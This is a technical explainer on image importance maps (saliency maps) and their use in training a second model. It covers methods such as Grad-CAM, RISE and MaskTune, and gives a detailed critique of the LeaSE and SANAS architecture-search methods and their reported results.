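# Training a Model on Images Weighted by Another Model's Importance Maps

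## What is an importance map, and how can it enter the training of another model?

An importance map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a model's prediction. Researchers first made these maps to inspect networks they had already trained, and some later began using them in training. In one version, one model (the explainer) produces the maps, and a second model (the audience) trains on reweighted images, in which each pixel's value is multiplied by its score.

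The models are mostly image classifiers. A classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns one score per class, such as "cat" or "dog", and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are on labelled images. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Training changes the network's internal weights step by step so that the loss on the training data falls. Developers keep two other sets of labelled images separate, the validation data for choosing between settings and the test data for measuring accuracy at the end. Generalisation is accuracy on images not used in training. It can be good on new images from the same source as the training images but poor on images from a different source.

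### Computing a map

The simplest method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels: how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ is $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$. There the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

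$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The map is the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image has three colour channels. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out a problem with using the gradient as the map. If the classifier is linear, the gradient is $w_c$ for every image, so a photograph of a robin and a photograph of a blank wall get the same map. They proposed multiplying the image $x_0$ by a mask and taking the gradient with respect to the mask instead. For a linear classifier this gives $w_c \odot x_0$ (where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel), which is large only where the weight and the pixel are both large. In their view, a weaker form of the same problem explains why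 gradient maps of deep networks look diffuse, with strong responses in places that hold no obvious information.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each grid records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$, averages it over the $Z$ cells of the grid to get one weight per feature map, adds up the feature maps with those weights, and sets negative results to zero:

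$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The method drops negative cells because they probably belong to other classes. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time) and must be enlarged to the size of the image. It can locate a cat but not the stripes that distinguish it as a tiger cat.

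The remaining family of methods changes the image and records how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the image. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) still uses the most basic formula of this kind, in which the relevance of a patch is the score with the patch minus the score without it.

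Covering one patch at a time misses combinations, for instance when either of two patches would be enough on its own. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, therefore covered random combinations. Their procedure draws small grids of zeros and ones at random, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image, shifts each by a random number of pixels, multiplies the image by each mask $M_i$ in turn, and averages the masks with the classifier's scores $f$ as weights:

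$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Leaving the smoothing aside, this is the average score over the masks that keep pixel $\lambda$, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes. The method needs no access to the network's interior, but it takes a lot of computation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which uses both Grad-CAM and RISE, runs RISE with 4,000 masks.

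Fong and Vedaldi searched for one good mask instead of averaging many. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that makes the class score collapse:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m\; \lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

$\Phi$ replaces the deleted pixels with a constant colour, noise or a blur, and the choice matters a good deal. When the search was unconstrained, it found masks that fooled the network with sharp artificial patterns and left the object in place, so Fong and Vedaldi had to force the masks to be smooth. Petsiuk and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a classifier may predict "balloon" because the visible region on a plain canvas is oval. A classifier can thus treat a mask's outline as evidence, which becomes a serious problem when a new model trains on masked images.

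Some methods were developed specifically for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses one of these, AttnLRP, which passes the class score backwards through the attention layers. The choice of method also affects the trained model. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, raised accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset SUN09 from 39.0% to 44.5%.

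None of these maps directly measures what a second network would learn from the pixels. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, distinguish maps fitted to one fixed classifier from maps fitted to a changing pool of classifiers. They warn that pooled maps may be inadequate for interpreting a particular classifier, because they mark whatever any classifier might use. That same breadth would seem to make them better suited to training a second network. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, looked for the pixels that matter for training itself. Their basic score multiplies the size of the features at a location by the size of the gradient arriving there, which reflects how much the location contributes to the update to the network's weights. On a picture of a cat and a dog with "cat" as the target,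 it highlighted both animals.

### Multiplying an image by a map

As an example, a grey image has four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A soft map can give each pixel any score from 0 to 1, while a mask gives it only 0 or 1. The mask here keeps every pixel with a soft score of at least 0.5.

| Pixel | Brightness | Score | Brightness × score | Mask | Brightness × mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
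| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.0 |

The soft map dims pixel A without removing it. It also makes B and C identical, although C was twice as bright, because a model that receives only the product cannot tell a dark important pixel from a bright unimportant one. The mask leaves B and C as they were and destroys A completely. Pixel D is black and stays black under either treatment, however high its score, and after masking it looks the same as the deleted pixel A. (If the training pipeline first subtracts the average image, zero stands for the average colour and not for black, so different pixels suffer.)

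### Four uses in training

Reweighting multiplies the input image by the map. In *Learning by Self-Explanation, with Application to Neural Architecture Search*, Hosseini and Xie (2020) train the audience on these reweighted images with the ordinary loss, minimising $\sum_i \ell(f(\delta_i \odot x_i; W), t_i)$, where $\delta_i$ is the explainer's map for image $x_i$, $t_i$ is the label and $W$ are the audience's weights.

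A map can instead be a target. The second model receives the untouched image, and an extra term in its loss pulls its own map towards the first model's. This usually happens in knowledge distillation, where a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, use

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{KD} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(E_T, E_S)\big)$$

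where $\mathcal{L}_{KD}$ is the usual distillation loss, $E_T$ and $E_S$ are the teacher's and student's maps for the class that the teacher predicts, and sim is cosine similarity. The teacher's map stands in for the outlines that human annotators would otherwise draw. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, had already made students mimic a teacher's attention maps, and *Grad-CAM++* (2017) did the same with gradient-based explanations. *XD-RCDepth* (2025) carries the technique over to estimating depth from radar and camera.

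Or the map can mark where the model must not look for evidence. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

$A_{nd}$ is 1 where pixel $d$ of image $n$ is forbidden and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The penalty discourages large gradients in forbidden places but does not require large ones in permitted places, since nobody knows in advance how large a useful gradient should be. The forbidden region normally comes from a person, but it can come from another model. The "find-another-explanation" variant trains one network freely, marks the pixels where that network's gradients are largest, and forbids those pixels to the next network. On a toy dataset with two valid rules, the second network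 learned the rule that the first had ignored.

Hiding reverses reweighting by removing the high-scoring pixels and keeping the rest. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier, computes its maps, blanks out every pixel whose score is more than two standard deviations above the image's mean, and continues training for one epoch (one pass through the data). If the classifier has been recognising cows by the grass, blanking out the grass forces it to use the cow instead. The model in *MaskTune* learns from its own earlier maps, while *What to Hide from Your Students* (Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues, 2022) uses two models. The teacher processes the whole image, its attention map determines which patches to cover, and the student has to predict the teacher's features for the covered patches.

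The last three uses need the map only during training, and the finished model runs on ordinary images. With weighted inputs, the audience can receive either weighted or plain images at test time. If the images are weighted, the explainer has to run on every new picture too, and the measured accuracy is that of the two models together. The map may also reveal the explainer's answer to the audience (label leakage). A map computed for the true class can't be used at test time, because the true class is unknown. If the images are plain, they differ from everything the audience trained on, and any benefit of the weighting has to carry over to them. Hosseini and Xie's equations include the map in the audience's training loss but not in the validation loss.

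### Shortcuts, and two ways for a map to be good

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Ross and colleagues added one to images of handwritten digits by placing a small grey square in a corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test, compared with 98% and 96% on the same digits without squares.

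A map is faithful if it shows what the model relied on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Consistent with the maps, the model mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. Confirmation is rarely this clear, so researchers usually use proxies for faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels in order of importance and measure how fast the class probability falls. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps with the effect of covering patches of the image. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with that effect was only 0.25, though this was higher than for the older methods they tested.

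A map is plausible if it marks what a person would consider relevant, such as the car in a photograph of a car. But as Petsiuk and colleagues observe, the classifier may have used the road. A faithful map would then mark the road, and would score poorly when compared with human outlines. Training can widen this gap between plausibility and faithfulness. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), a network trained towards regions that experts had marked produced maps concentrated in those regions, with about the same accuracy as before. This shows that the maps are plausible, but not whether they are faithful.

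*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared training objectives that alter the images with objectives that constrain the model's own importance map. It used data with planted shortcuts, and true object outlines in place of another model's maps. Altering the images, chiefly by showing the object alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The objectives that constrained the map moved up to 14 points more of its importance onto the object but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

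### Where the idea comes from

Hosseini and Xie based their method on human learning, where students who explain a topic to themselves tend to understand it better. They cite 1980s explanation-based learning as a precedent, a logic-based AI approach that depended on hand-written rules. As early as 2013, Simonyan and colleagues ended their paper on image classifiers with a plan to build importance maps into training. Selvaraju and colleagues also listed teaching as one purpose of explanations, but they meant teaching people.

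## How does an explainer model train an audience model?

Hosseini and Xie built their 2020 method, Learning by Self-Explanation (LeaSE), for architecture search, which automatically chooses a network's layers and connections based on their performance on validation data. The explainer is the network being searched, and the audience is a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier whose architecture stays fixed. Both classify the same images. The audience trains on the explainer's maps, but the purpose is to improve the explainer. Hosseini and Xie reasoned that a model must understand a task well to explain it well, so an architecture whose maps help the audience should itself be good. The audience is not used after the search ends.

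LeaSE takes its search procedure from DARTS, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang published in 2019. A DARTS network is a stack of small modules called cells. Each cell runs several candidate operations side by side, such as convolutions of different sizes, pooling, and a "zero" operation that passes nothing on. The cell multiplies each candidate's output by its own adjustable number, and $A$ stands for all of these numbers. They vary continuously, so gradient descent can adjust them. After the search, the candidates with the largest numbers form the final cell.

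### The four stages of LeaSE

First the explainer trains its weights $E$ on its training images, with $A$ held fixed:

$$E^*(A) = \arg\min_E L(E, A, D_e^{(\mathrm{tr})})$$

$A$ has to stay fixed because minimising the training loss over architectures too would favour a huge network that memorises the training images. The best weights depend on the architecture, hence the notation $E^*(A)$.

Next the explainer produces a map for each of the audience's training images. LeaSE does this with an adversarial attack, a small change to the pixels chosen to alter a classifier's output. For each image $x_i$, the attack looks for the perturbation $\delta_i$ (an array of the same size as the image) that moves the explainer's prediction furthest from where it was:

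$$\Delta^* = \arg\max_{\Delta} \sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i; E^*),\, f(x_i; E^*)\big), \qquad \ell(a,b) = -\sum_{k=1}^K b_k \log a_k$$

Here $f$ returns the probabilities of the $K$ classes, and $\Delta$ is the collection of all the $\delta_i$. The target of the loss is the explainer's own prediction on the unaltered image, so computing the map does not require the true label. Hosseini and Xie use the perturbation itself as the importance map, reasoning that the pixels the attack changes most matter most to the prediction.

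The audience then trains its weights $W$ on the reweighted images $\delta_i^* \odot x_i$, this time with the true labels $t_i$. The weights that give the lowest loss are called $W^*$.

Finally the search updates the explainer's architecture to lower both models' validation losses:

$$\min_A\; L(E^*(A), D_e^{(\mathrm{val})}) + \gamma\, L(W^*, D_a^{(\mathrm{val})})$$

The number $\gamma$ controls how much the audience's loss counts, and Hosseini and Xie set it to 1. The new architecture changes the explainer's weights, its maps and the audience's weights, so the procedure repeats from the start.

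The explainer's weights are trained only on its own training loss, not the audience's loss. If the audience learns poorly from the maps, the search can only change the explainer's architecture, which will produce different maps once its weights are trained.

### Replacing each optimum with one step

Solving these problems exactly would mean training both networks to completion after every small change to $A$. LeaSE uses the DARTS shortcut of taking one gradient step in place of each optimum:

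$$E' = E - \xi_e \nabla_E L(E, A, D_e^{(\mathrm{tr})})$$

$$\Delta' = \Delta - \xi_\Delta \nabla_\Delta \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;E'), f(x_i;E')\big)$$

$$W' = W - \xi_W \nabla_W \sum_i \ell\big(f(\delta_i' \odot x_i; W), t_i\big)$$

The $\xi$ values are step sizes. Because every line uses the result of the line before, the audience's weights $W'$ are a function of the architecture, and the chain rule gives the effect of the architecture on the audience's validation loss, written here as $V$:

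$$\frac{dV}{dA} = \frac{dV}{dW'} \cdot \frac{dW'}{d\Delta'} \cdot \frac{d\Delta'}{dE'} \cdot \frac{dE'}{dA}$$

From left to right, the factors measure how the validation loss responds to the audience's weights, how those weights respond to the maps, how the maps respond to the explainer's weights, and how the explainer's weights respond to its architecture. Since each update is already a gradient, differentiating it again gives a matrix of second derivatives:

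$$\frac{\partial W'}{\partial \Delta'} = -\xi_W \nabla^2_{\Delta',W}\sum_i \ell(\cdot), \qquad \frac{\partial \Delta'}{\partial E'} = -\xi_\Delta \nabla^2_{E',\Delta}\sum_i \ell(\cdot), \qquad \frac{\partial E'}{\partial A} = -\xi_e \nabla^2_{A,E} L$$

These matrices have a row or column for every weight or pixel, so storing them is impractical. The search only needs their products with a vector, however, and two ordinary gradients give a good approximation. For a vector $v$ and a small number $\alpha$,

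$$\nabla^2_{A,E} L(E,A)\, v \approx \frac{\nabla_A L(E+\alpha v, A) - \nabla_A L(E-\alpha v, A)}{2\alpha}$$

with $\alpha = 0.01/\lVert v\rVert_2$. Hosseini and Xie write this out for the explainer's own validation loss.

The chain also suggests that the audience's influence may be weak, because its signal is multiplied by $\xi_e\,\xi_\Delta\,\xi_W$. The audience's weights start with a step size of 0.025, as do the explainer's under the DARTS settings, so those two factors alone multiply the signal by about 0.0006. By contrast, the explainer's own validation loss depends on $A$ directly, without being scaled by a step size. Large second derivatives could make up some of the difference, but Hosseini and Xie do not report how large the audience's part of the gradient was.

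The update for $\Delta$ has a minus sign, which makes it a descent step, although the attack is supposed to maximise the loss. This may be a misprint, since the same authors wrote the corresponding equation with a plus sign two years later. The sign would matter a great deal if a program followed it literally, as a numerical example below shows.

### SANAS: two sets of weights in one architecture

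The later version, *Saliency-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (SANAS; Hosseini and Xie, 2022), uses one architecture $A$ with two sets of weights instead of a separate audience network. The first set, $W_1$, acts as the explainer, training on ordinary images and producing the maps. The second set, $W_2$, acts as the audience and trains on the reweighted images.

SANAS also limits the perturbation, so that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon = 0.03$:

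$$\{\delta_i^*\} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i; W_1^*, A),\, f(x_i; W_1^*, A)\big)$$

LeaSE states no such limit. Without one, the maximisation usually has no solution, because moving an image further and further in a suitable direction can push the probability of its original class towards zero and the loss towards infinity. The LeaSE maps stay finite only because the method takes a single small step.

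The architecture update minimises $L(W_2^*, A, D^{(\mathrm{val})}) + \gamma L(W_1^*, A, D^{(\mathrm{val})})$. The factor $\gamma$ multiplies the validation loss of $W_1^*$, the weights that are trained on ordinary images and make the maps, whereas in LeaSE it multiplied the audience's loss. With $\gamma = 2$, this loss counts twice as much as that of $W_2^*$, the weights trained on reweighted images. Hosseini and Xie chose this value of $\gamma$ from five candidates on CIFAR-100 and reused it on the other image datasets.

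Sharing an architecture changes how the search receives its signal. In LeaSE the audience's architecture is fixed, so the audience can influence $A$ only through the explainer's maps. In SANAS the weights $W_2$ run inside $A$ itself. The derivatives in the supplement to *Saliency-Aware Neural Architecture Search* contain four routes from the architecture to the validation loss of $W_2$:

| Route | Step sizes multiplied together |
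|---|---|
| architecture → loss | none |
| architecture → $W_2'$ → loss | $\xi_{w2}$ |
| architecture → map → $W_2'$ → loss | $\xi_\delta\,\xi_{w2}$ |
| architecture → $W_1'$ → map → $W_2'$ → loss | $\xi_{w1}\,\xi_\delta\,\xi_{w2}$ |

The LeaSE formula includes only the longest of these routes. It omits the direct effect of the architecture on the map, although the explainer's predictions depend on both $A$ and its weights. The two shortest routes in SANAS do not pass through the map, so the search would still receive a gradient from $W_2$ if the maps were fixed noise.

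To save time, SANAS updates $W_1$ on every batch of images, $W_2$ and the perturbations on every third batch, and the architecture on every fifth. It applies the two-gradient approximation repeatedly along the chain, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of weights instead of the square of that number.

Training $W_1$ and attacking it must be separate steps. When Hosseini and Xie did both at once, test errors rose. They suggested that $W_1$ had become robust to small perturbations, which makes an attack worse at finding the sensitive pixels this method relies on.

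The supplement also sketches a version for search methods that do not use gradients. A controller proposes candidate architectures. Each candidate trains on ordinary images, an attack produces its maps, and the candidate trains again on the reweighted images. Its validation accuracy is then the controller's reward. This removes the chain of derivatives but requires a full round of training for each candidate, and Hosseini and Xie describe it only as a possible extension.

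### Images used for validation and testing

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. During the search, both methods split the training images into 25,000 for training and 25,000 for validation. In LeaSE, the explainer and the audience use the same two halves, so the explainer makes maps of images it has trained on.

The audience's validation loss in LeaSE contains no map, so the equations, taken literally, train the audience on $\delta_i \odot x_i$ and validate it on plain $x_i$. The SANAS validation loss has the same form. SANAS multiplies each pixel by a factor of at most 0.03 in training, so every plain pixel value is at least 33 times its reweighted value. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, could compensate for some of this difference, depending on whether it uses statistics from the current images or from the training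 images.

The two methods differ after the search. In LeaSE, Hosseini and Xie stack 20 copies of the chosen cell into a larger network, train it from scratch on all 50,000 images and measure its error on the 10,000 test images. They describe no use of maps in this final training. For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, they stack 14 copies of the cell found on CIFAR-10, train the resulting network on ImageNet and test it on the 50,000 official validation images. The maps can therefore affect the LeaSE test results only through the choice of cell.

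SANAS uses the same CIFAR split and also trains the final network on the training and validation images together. For one set of ImageNet experiments, it searches on ImageNet directly, using 10% of the training images for training and another 2.5% for validation. At inference, according to the supplement, the system first computes a map of the new image and then classifies the reweighted image. It can do this without the true label because the attack starts from a predicted one. SANAS test errors therefore measure the map-maker and classifier together, which makes them hard to compare with those of LeaSE. The supplement does not explain how the enlarged final network gets the initial weights it needs to compute maps. Computing a map also takes extra passes through the network, which Hosseini and Xie suggest offsetting by removing layers.

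The mismatch in scale would disappear if the SANAS validation loss also used reweighted images. The equations do not include this step, and readers cannot check the code because Hosseini and Xie describe it as proprietary in the conference's checklist.

### A perturbation of zero gives no map

The attack's objective has some mathematical properties that neither paper discusses. The derivations below are this report's own and use only the equations above.

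Let $p_k$ be the explainer's probability for class $k$ on the original image and $q_k(\delta)$ its probability on the perturbed image. The attack maximises $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k(\delta)$. At $\delta = 0$ the two sets of probabilities are equal, so

$$\nabla_\delta \ell\,\Big|_{\delta=0} = -\sum_k p_k \frac{\nabla q_k(0)}{q_k(0)} = -\sum_k \nabla q_k(0) = -\nabla \sum_k q_k(0) = -\nabla 1 = 0$$

The gradient is exactly zero for any image and any explainer because the probabilities always sum to one. The loss is lowest at zero perturbation, where the prediction is identical to the original.

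A gradient step that starts at zero therefore stays at zero. The resulting map is blank, and multiplying by it turns every image into all zeros, so the audience can learn only how common each class is. The explainer also gets no feedback. The gradient at zero perturbation is zero whatever the explainer's weights are, so its derivative with respect to those weights is zero, which makes the factor $\partial\Delta'/\partial E'$ in the chain zero. LeaSE would then reduce to ordinary DARTS. SANAS would lose the two routes through the map and keep the two that bypass it.

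The method thus needs a starting perturbation other than zero, and neither paper gives one. Attack programs often start from random noise, which would avoid the problem, but the noise then becomes part of the map. For small perturbations the loss is approximately

$$\ell(\delta) \approx \ell(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \sum_k p_k\, g_k g_k^\top$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of $\log q_k$ with respect to the pixels, taken at the original image. This $g_k$ is close to the simple gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, with log-probabilities in place of class scores. One ascent step from a starting perturbation $\delta_0$ gives

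$$\delta' \approx \delta_0 + \xi_\Delta \sum_k p_k\,(g_k^\top \delta_0)\, g_k$$

The result is the starting noise plus a mixture of gradient maps, one for each class. The factor $g_k^\top\delta_0$ is the overlap between the noise and the gradient map of class $k$, so the random noise partly determines the size and sign of each class's contribution.

For example, a two-class linear classifier of three pixels might have weights 3, 1 and −0.1 and give both classes a probability of 0.5 on some image. The first pixel matters 30 times as much as the third. The table shows the result of one step of size 0.5 from several starting points.

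| Start (pixels 1, 2, 3) | Direction | Result (pixels 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | ascent | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | ascent | 0.0246, 0.0149, 0.0095 |
| −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | ascent | −0.0246, −0.0149, −0.0095 |
| 0.01, −0.03, 0 | ascent | 0.01, −0.03, 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | descent | −0.0046, 0.0051, 0.0105 |

When the starting changes are equal, ascent ranks the pixels correctly. In the fourth row, the effects of the starting changes on the class score cancel out ($3 \times 0.01 - 1 \times 0.03 = 0$), so the gradient is zero and the map is the starting noise, which ranks the second pixel highest. The last row uses descent, following the minus sign in the LeaSE equation. Descent shrinks the perturbation where the prediction is most sensitive, and in this example it reverses the ranking, so the least important pixel receives the largest score.

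The classifier's confidence also affects the map. For two classes, the matrix $F$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. At 99%, the second row of the table would end at roughly 0.0106, 0.0102 and 0.0100, barely different from the start. The explainer makes maps for its own training images, and its confidence on them tends to grow during training, so with a fixed step size the maps would retain more and more of the starting noise.

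### The best perturbation does not rank pixels

When there is a limit on each pixel, taking more steps toward the maximum in the SANAS formula removes the map's ranking of pixels rather than making the map more accurate.

This is because, with all other pixels fixed, the approximate loss above is a quadratic function of pixel $j$'s perturbation $\delta_j$, which can range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Its leading coefficient is half of $F_{jj} = \sum_k p_k g_{kj}^2$, which is positive if the pixel has any first-order influence on the prediction. The curve then bends upwards, so it is highest at one end of the interval. At the exact maximum, every such pixel has therefore moved by the full $\epsilon$, up or down. Geometrically, the solution is a corner of the box of allowed perturbations.

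In the three-pixel example with $\epsilon = 0.03$, the maxima are (0.03, 0.03, −0.03) and (−0.03, −0.03, 0.03). The first pixel has 30 times the influence of the third, but their scores are the same size. A differentiable map that ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the prediction therefore requires stopping short of the maximum, as the single gradient step does. Limiting the perturbation's overall length instead of the change at each pixel would have preserved a ranking, because the solution would then be the leading eigenvector of $F$, which is larger at more influential pixels.

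The derivatives in the SANAS supplement assume one ascent step proportional to the gradient, but the experimental settings at the end of the same document are for seven iterations of projected gradient descent (PGD), with a step of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, about 0.03. Under a per-pixel limit, PGD normally moves every pixel by the full step in whichever direction raises the loss, however small its gradient, and then cuts off anything beyond the limit. Without the limit, seven steps could move a pixel by 14/255. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign will therefore end with a perturbation between 6/255 and 8/255 in magnitude from any permitted start, and usually exactly at the limit.

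Large differences in score can then arise only where the gradient changes sign along the way, so the map would record how consistently the gradient pointed in one direction, not how strong it was. This could still be useful, since the gradient may well fluctuate more in a featureless background than on an object. The heatmaps in *Saliency-Aware Neural Architecture Search* do show high scores on objects and low scores around them. Hosseini and Xie attribute this contrast to larger perturbations of more important pixels, but the reason may be different.

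PGD also complicates the feedback. Its steps use only the sign of the gradient, which a small change in the weights normally doesn't alter, so the derivative of the map with respect to $W_1$ is zero almost everywhere. If the search differentiated through the seven steps directly, $W_2$ could not influence the architecture through the map. A program could avoid this by using PGD for the maps and the one-step formula for the derivatives, but the supplement does not describe how the two fit together. This matters for Hosseini and Xie's claim that class labels weakly supervise SANAS's maps through the validation loss of $W_2$. Without a working derivative through the map, labels could still affect later maps, but only by changing the architecture in which $W_1$ trains.

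### Negative scores invert pixels

The importance maps introduced earlier have scores from 0 to 1, so multiplying a pixel by its score can only dim it or leave it unchanged. A perturbation, however, can have negative scores. If the pipeline has subtracted the average colour, negative pixel values are darker than average, and multiplying by a negative score turns bright pixels dark and dark pixels bright, as in a photographic negative.

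Suppose two neighbouring pixels in a clear sky both have the value 0.8, and the attack brightens one by 0.03 and darkens the other by 0.03. Multiplying each pixel by its change gives 0.024 and −0.024. The audience model therefore receives values with opposite signs for two pixels that were identical in the photograph and equally important according to the map. Across a whole image, this gives smooth areas a texture that comes from the explainer rather than the scene.

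The overall sign of $\delta$ is also arbitrary, because the approximate loss contains $\delta$ only in the product $\delta^\top F \delta$, which stays the same when every entry of $\delta$ changes sign. A perturbation and its opposite are therefore equally good solutions, as the two maxima of the three-pixel example show, and the starting point determines which one is found. With random starts, the audience could receive one version of an image at one update and its negative at another.

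Taking absolute values would prevent the inversion. Hosseini and Xie use $|\delta|$ for the perturbation heatmaps in the supplement, but their training formula multiplies by the signed $\delta$. They also tried absolute values in training and found little difference in accuracy. At a corner of the box, however, absolute values would give every part of the image the same weight, $\epsilon$, and the audience would train on the original image at 3% of its normal contrast.

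## Do the published gains come from the importance maps?

Hosseini and Xie report lower test errors for LeaSE and SANAS with every search method they tried. Besides DARTS, they used P-DARTS, which deepens the network in stages during the search, and PC-DARTS, which saves computation by running the candidate operations on only some of the channels. All three choose from the same kinds of operation, including an identity connection that passes its input on unchanged. After the search, they train the final network from scratch for 600 epochs on the CIFAR datasets or 250 on ImageNet. The CIFAR figures for LeaSE and SANAS are means of ten runs with different random seeds.

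| Test error (%) | Original search | LeaSE | SANAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DARTS | 20.58 | 16.39 | 16.42 |
| CIFAR-100, PC-DARTS | 17.96 | 16.17 | 16.19 |
| CIFAR-100, P-DARTS | 17.49 to 17.52 | 15.13 | 15.16 |
| CIFAR-10, DARTS | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, PC-DARTS | 2.57 | 2.48 | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-10, P-DARTS | 2.50 to 2.54 | 2.44 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet, DARTS cell found on CIFAR-10 | 26.7 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
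| ImageNet, P-DARTS cell found on CIFAR-100 | 24.7 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| ImageNet, PC-DARTS search on ImageNet | 24.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 |

The gains on CIFAR-100 are large, between 1.8 and 4.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 they are between 0.06 and 0.24 points, or 6 to 24 of the 10,000 test images. (The supplement to *Saliency-Aware Neural Architecture Search* gives slightly higher ImageNet errors for SANAS, such as 22.4% instead of 22.2%.) SANAS also raised the average score on six text-classification tasks from 80.2 to 81.8.

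### What the test errors measure

The errors reported for LeaSE are those of the explainer's architecture, since neither the audience nor the maps are used after the search. Hosseini and Xie report no test error for the audience, so their results don't show whether a ResNet learns more from reweighted images than from plain ones. The audience could have learned badly from the maps and still helped to select a good cell.

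The LeaSE paper argues that a separate model is a more robust judge of explanations than the model that made them. SANAS gives no support for this. It has no separate audience network, yet its errors are within 0.03 points of LeaSE's in all six CIFAR comparisons. The match is a little hard to interpret because SANAS also reweights the test images. When Hosseini and Xie removed layers to offset the time the reweighting takes, the CIFAR-100 error rose from 16.42% to 16.98%, still far below 20.58%.

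### The ablations

To test what each loss contributes, Hosseini and Xie ran an ablation of LeaSE in which the audience's validation loss alone chose the architecture. On CIFAR-100, with P-DARTS and a ResNet-18 audience, this gave an error of 16.08%, compared with 15.23% for both losses together and 17.49% for ordinary P-DARTS, which uses only the searched network's own loss. Taken at face value, the audience's feedback was a better guide than the explainer's own loss. This is the best evidence in the LeaSE paper that the feedback is useful. The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker. With DARTS, the audience's loss alone gave an error of 2.72%, hardly better than the 2.76% of DARTS itself, and both losses together gave 2.59%.

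The error also depended on the weight $\gamma$ on the audience's loss. It fell as $\gamma$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then increased again, though the main experiments used 1. A ResNet-50 audience gave lower errors than a ResNet-18, by 0.41 points with DARTS on CIFAR-100 but only 0.10 with P-DARTS. Hosseini and Xie attribute this to a stronger audience needing better explanations before it can improve. The gain could equally come from a larger network producing a smoother or less noisy gradient.

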